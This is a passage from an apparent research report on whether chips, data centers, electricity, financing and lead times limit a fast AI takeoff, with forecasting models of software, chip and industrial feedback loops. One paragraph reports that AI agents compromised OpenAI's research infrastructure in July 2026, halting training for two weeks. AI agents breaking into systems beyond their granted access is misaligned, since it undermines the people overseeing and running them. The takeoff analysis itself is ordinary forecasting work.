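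It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same curve can appear if tasks differ in difficulty. Some long tasks are easy for an agent, and these keep the average success rate up even if the risk on each task stays constant or rises. Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. In one of METR's data sets, they suggest that the risk does not fall for five leading models, though this depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In a later data set, the answer depends on how METR measured how long humans took.

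Repeated attempts can make up for random failures, but not for a task that is too hard for the agent. Zhao cites a finding that when models attempt a METR task several times, all the attempts have the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task will therefore often waste compute, so it helps to know in advance which tasks an agent can do.

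AI agents can also interrupt research. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, stopped for two weeks on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. The pause was as long as about 2,000 ten-minute restarts combined.

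## How fast chips, data centers and power can be added

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but the world's stock more than doubles every year. Much of the compute due in the next year or two is already on order and will arrive whether or not AI research speeds up. How much extra compute a company could get at short notice depends on a supply chain that runs from chip factories to the power grid, and some parts of it take five years or longer to expand.

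### Growth of the compute stock

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any such slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July.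 If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

The leading laboratories have grown faster. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That capacity tripled each year, but OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic.

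The same page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that difference lasts, the number of automated researchers the world can run will grow faster than the number of experiments they can carry out.

Even so, demand has outrun supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand for them about tenfold, though the two rates are hard to compare. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on data centers and equipment that year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

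### From a gigawatt to training runs

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, will have 1.2 GW of power and about 1.0 million H100-equivalents when it is complete, or about 830,000 per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects completion in the last quarter of 2026. The ratio depends on which chips are used. OpenAI's whole fleet had about 890,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, while the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 640,000. A gigawatt of data center capacity typically costs about $30 billion, including the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

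With the same assumptions as in the earlier training example (10^15 operations per second at 25% utilization), a gigawatt used for one 90-day run would perform

830,000 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 operations

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A gigawatt of data center capacity could repeat that run in 28 days, or about 13 times a year. It could instead run about 130 near-frontier experiments a year, each a tenth the size.

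Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With chips of today's efficiency, a 90-day run five times larger than Grok 4's would need about 1.5 GW, and one 25 times larger would need 7.7 GW. Two more years of growth at that rate would therefore require a cluster several times larger than any now operating.

### The supply chain

The lead times below for memory, transformers and turbines are from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post about an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). O'Sullivan reports in *Data centers and AI* (2026) that new high-voltage lines and substations take about twice as long as a data center, which takes two to three years. The 2025 figure for grid connections is from Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*, and the construction times are from Epoch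 AI.

| Link | Lead time | Does it limit growth now? |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | Several years | Limits how fast total output can rise |
| Advanced packaging | No agreed figure | Yes |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | Yes, probably until at least the end of 2027 |
| Server installation | Weeks to 5 months | Little sign of it |
| Data center construction | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Seldom, if the site has power |
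| Transformers | 2–3 years | Yes, for new sites |
| Lines and substations | About 4–6 years | Yes, in crowded regions |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Yes, for sites that make their own power |
| Grid connection | 4–8 years in parts of the US and Europe | Yes, in crowded regions |

The processors come from a few very expensive factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Supply of one type of chip can rise much faster than new factories can be built. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also faster. Some of that increase may have come from making fewer other chips in the same factories.

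An AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Kauf's IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the memory and the packaging among the bottlenecks to building data centers. The memory shortage developed over about six months, and the IEA expects it to last through at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Until then, a company that wants more chips than it has ordered will mostly have to get ones that would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

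Installing finished servers is comparatively quick. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to get new hardware running. By the end of that year, it took only weeks.

People disagree about whether chips or power is the tighter limit. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, argues that it is power grids rather than chips. If that were already true everywhere, delivered chips would be accumulating without power to run them. CoreWeave's shorter installation times suggest otherwise, but they come from only one company, and Epoch AI does not know how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. It estimates 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Both sides could be right about different years, because memory and packaging limit how many chips companies can buy in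 2026 and 2027, while grid connections requested today determine where chips can run around 2030.

### Data centers under construction

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers with satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures build time from the first visible land clearing or construction. It normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment is missing. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment, using a model that can be off by a factor of two in either direction.

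Large data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). This excludes the time needed to find land and get permits and a power connection, so a company starting from scratch would wait longer.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), and the record for electrical power every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year). The difference implies that each watt delivers about 40% more computing every year, so compute can grow considerably faster than the power supply.

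The table shows some of the record holders in Epoch AI's data, along with sites that it expected to take the record later:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (expected) | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (expected) | Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million |
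| January 2028 (expected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The expected record grows 3.4-fold between July 2026 and January 2028, doubling every ten months instead of every seven. The slowdown may be because larger sites are taking longer to build, but the list may also be incomplete. The fastest sites take only a little over a year to build, so one that breaks ground at the end of 2026 could still set a record in early 2028.

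### Whether electricity will slow the buildout

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. In April 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, projects around 1,000 TWh for the same year, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Morales reports that 93 large AI sites under construction will have a combined capacity of about 50 GW. At 830,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, these sites could hold about 41 million H100-equivalents, twice all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

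It is unclear whether the IEA's projection leaves room for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. In its April report, the IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. If each watt delivers 40% more computing every year, compute could grow only about 1.75-fold a year. In 2025, however, the stock of compute tripled while AI-focused data centers used only 50% more electricity, so computing per unit of electricity apparently doubled. If it kept doubling every year, the same projection would allow 2.5-fold growth. The IEA and Epoch AI do not count the same facilities, so neither calculation is precise.

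#### The pessimistic case

In several large markets, announced data centers would use more power than the whole local grid now supplies at its peak. O'Sullivan attributes the problem to delivering power rather than generating it, since a company can finish a data center years before the power line that would supply it. More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries as well as data centers, and developers will never build some of them.

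Local resistance can also slow construction. The IEA describes it as growing, driven by concern about electricity prices and the environment. Developers have trouble avoiding it by building far from cities. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

Long lead times also make fast growth harder to plan. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves by 40% a year, demand for power grows about 1.8-fold a year. A company whose equipment takes one year to arrive then has to order enough for 1.8 times its current power use. If the equipment takes three years, the company has to plan for 5.7 times as much, and if it takes five years, 18 times. Few companies will commit money on that scale before the demand appears, and manufacturers have even more reason to be careful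 about building turbine or transformer factories, so growth can slow even when everyone expects demand to rise.

#### The optimistic case

Developers who cannot get a grid connection can generate their own power. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a connection. By June 2026, Kauf had counted 47 GW of such gas projects proposed or in active development for American data centers.

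Most of these plants are still only planned, and they need turbines, which are scarce. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. A data center without a grid connection also needs spare generators, so its owner has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply between 15 and 27 GW of data centers by 2030. That is between an eighth and a little under a quarter of the 120 GW of new data center capacity that O'Sullivan reports for the same period.

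Using the existing grid more flexibly may free up more power than new plants do. A grid must be able to meet demand in its few worst hours, so it has unused capacity most of the time. The IEA estimates that grid technology and more flexible connections could let up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW in connection queues connect in the near term. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that data centers can connect sooner if they accept a non-firm connection, which lets the grid operator cut their supply during shortages. Most AI companies should find this worthwhile, since a full shutdown for 100 hours a year would take up only about 1% of a cluster's time.

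AI companies can also afford very expensive electricity. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 TWh, which would cost about $0.9 billion at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting out the site's 830,000 H100-equivalents at $2.50 per chip-hour would bring in about $18 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would therefore cost another $0.9 billion a year, or about 5% of rental income, while opening a month late would cost about $1.5 billion. With those numbers, a developer should accept much higher power prices to open sooner.

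In the short run, a company that pays more for a turbine gets it sooner, and another buyer waits longer. The total supply grows only after manufacturers expand, so one AI company can find power easily while the industry as a whole is short of it.

### Earlier warnings of a shortage

In 2025 the IEA warned that grid constraints could delay up to 20% of planned data center projects. Data centers' total electricity use still grew 17% that year, as the agency had projected, and the capacity of AI-specific data centers more than tripled in about 18 months. The IEA has also raised its forecast of data center electricity use in 2030, from 945 TWh in the 2025 report to 950 and then about 1,000.

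Forecasts of power use at single sites may prove too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW of power. New Carlisle reached about 1.1 GW in the spring of 2026. If the single-site record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 9 GW in late 2028.

Given this record, an imminent halt looks unlikely, but the warning about delays could still be right. A fifth of projects could be late while the rest produce rapid growth, and no source here counts how many have been delayed. The IEA's forecast for 2030 also rose by only about 6% between 2025 and November 2026, even though the largest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026 alone. The agency attributes this to bottlenecks that have made faster growth unlikely in the near term. So far, shortages seem to have kept electricity use from growing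 as fast as spending, without bringing growth below forecasts.

### Financing

Even if the equipment is available, someone has to pay for it years before it earns anything. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) uses Anthropic as its test case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data center investment when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans for the buildout, and they arranged much of that lending before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

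About $34.5 billion of the loans pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows this money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply them to Anthropic.

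Larger companies carry part of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPU systems, their supplier, Broadcom, will cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google gives similar support to the data center loans. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the holders of the unsupported debt are also last in line for repayment. Still, some investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's payments and the machines alone.

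Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, plan to use the same financing structure as Anthropic's loans for more than 20 GW through 2028. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $600 billion, twelve times the amount of Anthropic's loans.

The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if investors lost confidence. Broadcom and Google both profit from selling AI hardware, so a fall in demand for AI would weaken the borrower and its guarantors together. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. As a group, these companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep up the pace, and the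 IEA warns that the buildout has become sensitive to market sentiment. Financing could therefore go from being no constraint to being the main one within a few months, unlike the supply of turbines or transformers.

### The reallocation cushion

The leading laboratories could also expand by using more of the world's existing AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With SpaceXAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and systems such as those that choose which advertisements and videos people see.

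This cushion explains how OpenAI's compute could quadruple in 2025 while the world's tripled. But it gets used up. If the laboratories' compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the time until they hold 80% of the total depends on their starting share and on world growth:

| Starting share | World compute grows 3-fold a year | World compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
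| 45% (five leading laboratories) | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, compute would still grow, but more slowly than in the years when AI companies set their current pace. Even constant spending adds chips every year, and the chips keep improving.

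The cushion can also shrink much faster than the table suggests, because a company can rent a running data center instead of building one. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour, more than twice the $2.50 used above. A company that expected to profit from a takeoff could make similar offers to many other owners. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it would need to persuade only a few of them. But several of the five are building rival models and might refuse at any price.

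### What arrives during a takeoff

Suppose a takeoff begins and a laboratory immediately orders as much compute as it can pay for. The next table shows what the laboratory would have one and three years later, assuming today's lead times.

| Ordered on the first day | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already running elsewhere | Available | Available |
| New servers for a finished building | Some, if memory is available | Available |
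| New data center at a site with power | Rarely | Usually |
| New transformers | No | Usually |
| New gas turbines, lines and substations | No | No |

Nearly all the new hardware in the first year would come from orders that companies had placed before the takeoff. Anthropic's TPU systems, for example, arrive in about 16 stages, and lenders expect to have paid out around $24 billion for them by the summer of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast shows its capacity growing from 1.9 GW in 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027. This hardware would be available for a takeoff in 2027 even if nobody had foreseen it.

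Such deliveries would only keep the labs' compute growing at its usual rate of about fourfold a year. To speed up research, compute has to grow faster than that, and within a year the extra can come only from the cushion. If a lab that uses an eighth of the world's compute somehow rented all the rest while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, its compute would grow 20-fold in a year, leaving it with five times as much as the usual trend would. If research compute grew in proportion, software progress would be about twice as fast by Greenblatt's formula, before counting any help from automated researchers. If the lab only doubled its share, its compute would grow fivefold, which is 25% more than the usual trend would give it, and software progress would be about 11% faster.

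In a three-year takeoff, new hardware orders start to add computing capacity in the second and third years, first at sites that already have power. Turbines and transmission lines ordered on the first day would arrive too late unless AI systems find ways to build them faster. Physical limits on new hardware therefore act mainly as a delay. Faster AI progress can raise demand for chips within weeks, but supply takes one to five years to catch up, so a takeoff shorter than that delay has to run mostly on machines ordered before it began.

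## Whether AI can relax the physical limits itself

Today's lead times for chips, data centers and power reflect an economy in which people do the designing, planning and building. If AI takes over that work, some of the delays should get shorter. How much shorter depends on how much of each delay is spent thinking rather than waiting for a machine, a shipment or a court ruling.

### Three loops with different delays

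Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the ways of running finished models. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and supply them with materials.

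The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. The chances exclude the effects of regulation and conflict. The last column shows how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Days for some tuning, about three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
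| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, about a year to print as many chips as now exist | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold on Earth |

The slowest feedback loop, using robots to expand physical production, is the most likely to sustain itself. Twice as many robots can build twice as much if they have the materials, whereas better software needs new ideas, which get harder to find. Chip technology is in between. Each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, although part of that research was physical experiments rather than thought.

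The software loop will probably start first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies have plenty of data on how they do it. Chip research depends more on physical tests and on experience that specialists pass on to their apprentices. So the loops should start in order from fastest to slowest, and it matters a lot whether the software loop gets far enough to speed up the other two.

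### Savings on existing chips

The software loop already produces measurable savings. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the company's coding agent, also called AlphaEvolve, made one important kernel (a low-level program that does a basic calculation on a chip) 23% faster. This produced the 1% cut in training time mentioned earlier, which saves about 22 hours on a 90-day run. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. The agent also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which has recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power for over a year.

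These savings are small compared with ordinary algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples every year, matching one year's gain takes about 110 separate cuts of 1%. Larger savings are possible on code that experts have not optimized. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Savings are also larger on the calculations that use the most time. *AutoKernel* (2026) gives the example of a kernel that takes up 60% of a program's running time. Making it 1.5 times faster makes the whole program 1.25 times faster.

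Current models still need help with the most heavily optimized code. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, asked six leading coding agents to write kernels for 30 calculations from the systems that the Chinese company Alibaba uses to run AI models. The best agent's kernels reached about 11% of the speed the hardware allows, and no agent matched the kernels Alibaba was already using. The team then built a specialized agent with a library of optimization advice and a way to restart stalled searches. In a smaller case study, it raised one model's score from 28% to 42% of the hardware limit and beat hand-tuned kernels on two attention calculations, which are among the calculations that take the most chip time.

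Human help made a similar difference in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026). Agents that worked with human-selected references and strict checks wrote kernels 1.12 to 29.68 times faster than the baseline, while fully autonomous agents wrote slower ones. Future agents will probably need less help, but they will also have less room to speed kernels up, since a kernel at 42% of the hardware limit can become at most 2.4 times faster.

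### Cheaper thinking, but no more experiments

The cost of running AI has fallen much faster than it would have from these kernel gains alone. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

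Not all of this comes from better software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to competition, hardware and algorithms together. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after AI first reaches a given level of performance, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. A laboratory that runs its own models pays for the computing rather than the market price, so it saves nothing when the premium disappears. It also wants its researchers to use the best available model, which is usually not the cheapest. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of automated researchers would therefore probably grow more slowly than 13-fold a year.

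Even so, labor could become very abundant. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

If companies use more efficient training to build better models instead of cheaper ones, the number of near-frontier experiments does not grow in the same way. So far they have built better models and also paid for more compute. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

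Suppose a laboratory's number of automated researchers grows 13-fold every year while its number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. In the CES model with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, research effort is 3.1 times its starting level after one year and 12 times after three. Under Cobb-Douglas, it is 3.6 times after one year and 47 times after three. The added researchers more than triple research effort in the first year under either formula, but at ρ = −0.2 they can never raise it above 32 times its starting level.

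If a laboratory stopped enlarging its frontier models to free up compute for experiments, it would give up some capability, and its rivals might not do the same.

### Designing a chip and making it

AI already helps design chips. In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. After checks confirmed that the new circuit still computed the right answers, engineers added it to an upcoming TPU. By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for cache replacement, which determine what data stays in a computer's fastest memory. This took two days, while an earlier human effort took months. Google DeepMind did not quantify how much the new circuits improved the chips, so these examples are weak evidence about how strong the chip technology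 loop is.

AI can also help with research on chip manufacturing, including lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. The chip company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster, which let it simulate much larger pieces of a chip. Better simulations can replace some factory trials, but a company still has to confirm in the factory that the process works.

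Finishing a chip design sooner does not make factories print chips faster. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can start printing some new designs within weeks, but would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer to have an effect, because ASML has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them before any printing starts.

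To separate design time from fabrication time, suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and AI designs a chip that is twice as fast but no harder to make or power. The table shows the total stock as a multiple of today's, depending on when factories switch to the new chip.

| Factories switch to the new chip | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.5× | 6.3× |
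| After one year | 2.5× | 10.0× |
| After six months | 3.4× | 10.9× |
| Immediately | 4.0× | 11.5× |

If AI eliminated a full year of design work, the stock would be 60% larger after one year but only 15% larger after two. By then, having a better chip at all matters more than having it early. Even an instant switch would not double the stock in the first year, because the stock would still include old chips.

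AI could keep designing faster chips, and each generation would further raise the stock of computing power. Davidson and colleagues expect that the current type of chip could improve about 100-fold. The rest of their estimated million-fold gain would require chips that operate close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for ordinary computation, and probably a new kind of factory.

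### Which construction delays are thinking

Building a data center or power plant involves a lot of office work, which AI could do faster. Some other delays would remain even if every plan were perfect on the first day.

| Project | Work that AI could speed up | Waiting that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Network studies, applications, finding sites with spare capacity | Public notice periods, hearings, appeals, building the line |
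| Data center | Design, purchasing, scheduling of crews | Curing of concrete, deliveries, tests of equipment |
| Turbines and transformers | Production planning, fault diagnosis | Limited factory output, shipping |
| Chip factory | Layout, adjustment of the manufacturing process | Delivery of specialized machines, construction |

Network studies are an example of the first kind of work. In these studies, grid engineers calculate whether the lines can carry a planned pattern of supply and demand. On a standard problem of this type, AlphaEvolve helped an AI model find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. That could shorten a study, but if the study shows that the region needs a new line, someone still has to build it.

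Legal delays often have fixed minimum lengths. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out. AI labor cannot shorten a legal notice period, although a government can change the rule.

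Part of the usual lead time is avoidable. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permits, but Tesla's factory in Shanghai took only ten months to build, without advanced AI. The fastest data centers take a little over a year. If AI managed every project as well as the best ones, many slow projects could finish in about a year. It is much less clear how to cut a year to a month, since the best projects have already removed most of the avoidable waiting.

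Suppose a new transmission line takes six years: two for studies and applications, two for hearings and appeals, and two for construction. If AI finishes the studies in a week and makes construction twice as fast, the line still takes three years. Getting below two years would require changing the law.

AI could also direct human workers before robots are ready to replace them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from office workers who move to manual jobs. The estimate probably applies poorly to the supplies that AI needs most, such as turbines, because the gain would be smaller where the number of machines limits a factory's output.

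### An economy that builds its own workers

The industrial explosion argument goes further. Today, extra factories are of little use without people to work in them. If robots can do nearly all physical work, factories can produce workers as well as machines, and output can keep doubling even if the human population doesn't grow. More power plants and chip factories would then provide more compute for AI.

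Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The estimate is based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. These are maximum rates, which assume that almost all output goes into further growth. If half of it did, output would double every 20 months. The calculation is conservative in assuming no new technology, but it also assumes AI that can do all the work people do, which Binder thinks current systems are not close to.

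Other estimates use different measures:

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, recent history | Robots in the world | 6 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, after automation | Robots in the world | About 1 year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, simple example | Automated factories | 2.5 years |
| Binder, during the transition | Electricity generation | About 4 years at first, then 2 |

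The transition matters most for a fast takeoff, and it is slow. Robots are scarce, and so are the machine tools needed to make more. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gear used in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output but tiny compared with the human workforce. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

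An industrial explosion may also affect AI compute less at first than it sounds. The world's stock of AI compute already doubles about every nine months, faster than Binder's automated economy, because AI is taking a growing share of an economy that grows slowly. That share cannot grow forever, but an industrial explosion would let compute keep growing at something like its current rate after AI had taken most of what the rest of the economy could spare. Similarly, data centers will probably use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, so they could double their use several times before total generation had doubled once, if power lines could deliver the electricity.

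Binder argues that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because if one country refused, another would accept and soon have a much larger industry. This argument is reasonable for steel or solar panels but weaker for advanced chips, because a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States control most of the supply chain. A country that welcomed robots but could not buy ASML's lithography machines would have plenty of factories and still be short of AI chips.

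### Whether abundant thinking dissolves the limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment slows research, but think AI would probably still compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Researchers could reuse old data, simulate what they now test, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the most useful experiments. In their formula, physical inputs have a weight of 0.3. If those inputs stay constant, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much cognitive effort, compared with 22 times if cognitive effort were the only input. An 80-fold increase looks easy to achieve with billions of AI agents.

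The formula is Cobb-Douglas, however, so it assumes that thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the same weights and ρ = −0.2, the required increase is about 200-fold, which still looks possible. At ρ = −0.5, no amount of thinking is enough, because progress can speed up only about sixfold until physical inputs grow. The disagreement about σ in AI research therefore also applies to every field that AI would have to speed up to build chips and power plants faster.

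The two sides also differ on timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before AI research effort produces faster technological progress. A lag of that length hardly matters to a ten-year forecast, but it could be longer than an entire software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, the software and chip design loops are too weak to make progress accelerate, so acceleration has to wait for the production loop. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then stalls, and progress slowly picks up again as AI produces more and better chips. In the rapid one, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI is capable enough to shorten the hardware delays before the software gains run out.

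Only the rapid scenario supports the claim that physical limits disappear, and it depends on the software loop making a lot of progress on existing chips. If a shortage of experiments stops that loop early, the AI designing better chips and factories will be less capable, and hardware delays will stay closer to their present length. The other two scenarios fit the view that physical limits delay the feedback loop.

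Adding chips can also raise the ceiling on research effort, so that it delays progress rather than stopping it. If research depends on total compute, ten times as much compute raises the ceiling tenfold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, this takes about two and a half years, even without help from AI. If research depends on near-frontier experiments, extra chips raise the ceiling only if companies increase the compute for experiments faster than they enlarge their frontier runs, although the larger runs would themselves produce better models.

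## What forecasting models say the limits do to takeoff speed

Forecasting models turn assumptions about labor and compute into a takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. In some models, AI makes several years' worth of progress in a few months. In another, progress never gets faster than the growth of compute allows. The modelers disagree about whether the stock of chips keeps growing during a takeoff, how well labor can replace compute, and how quickly research gets harder.

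### A takeoff on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates what better software could do alone. The simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. It holds compute constant and combines it with labor in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1.

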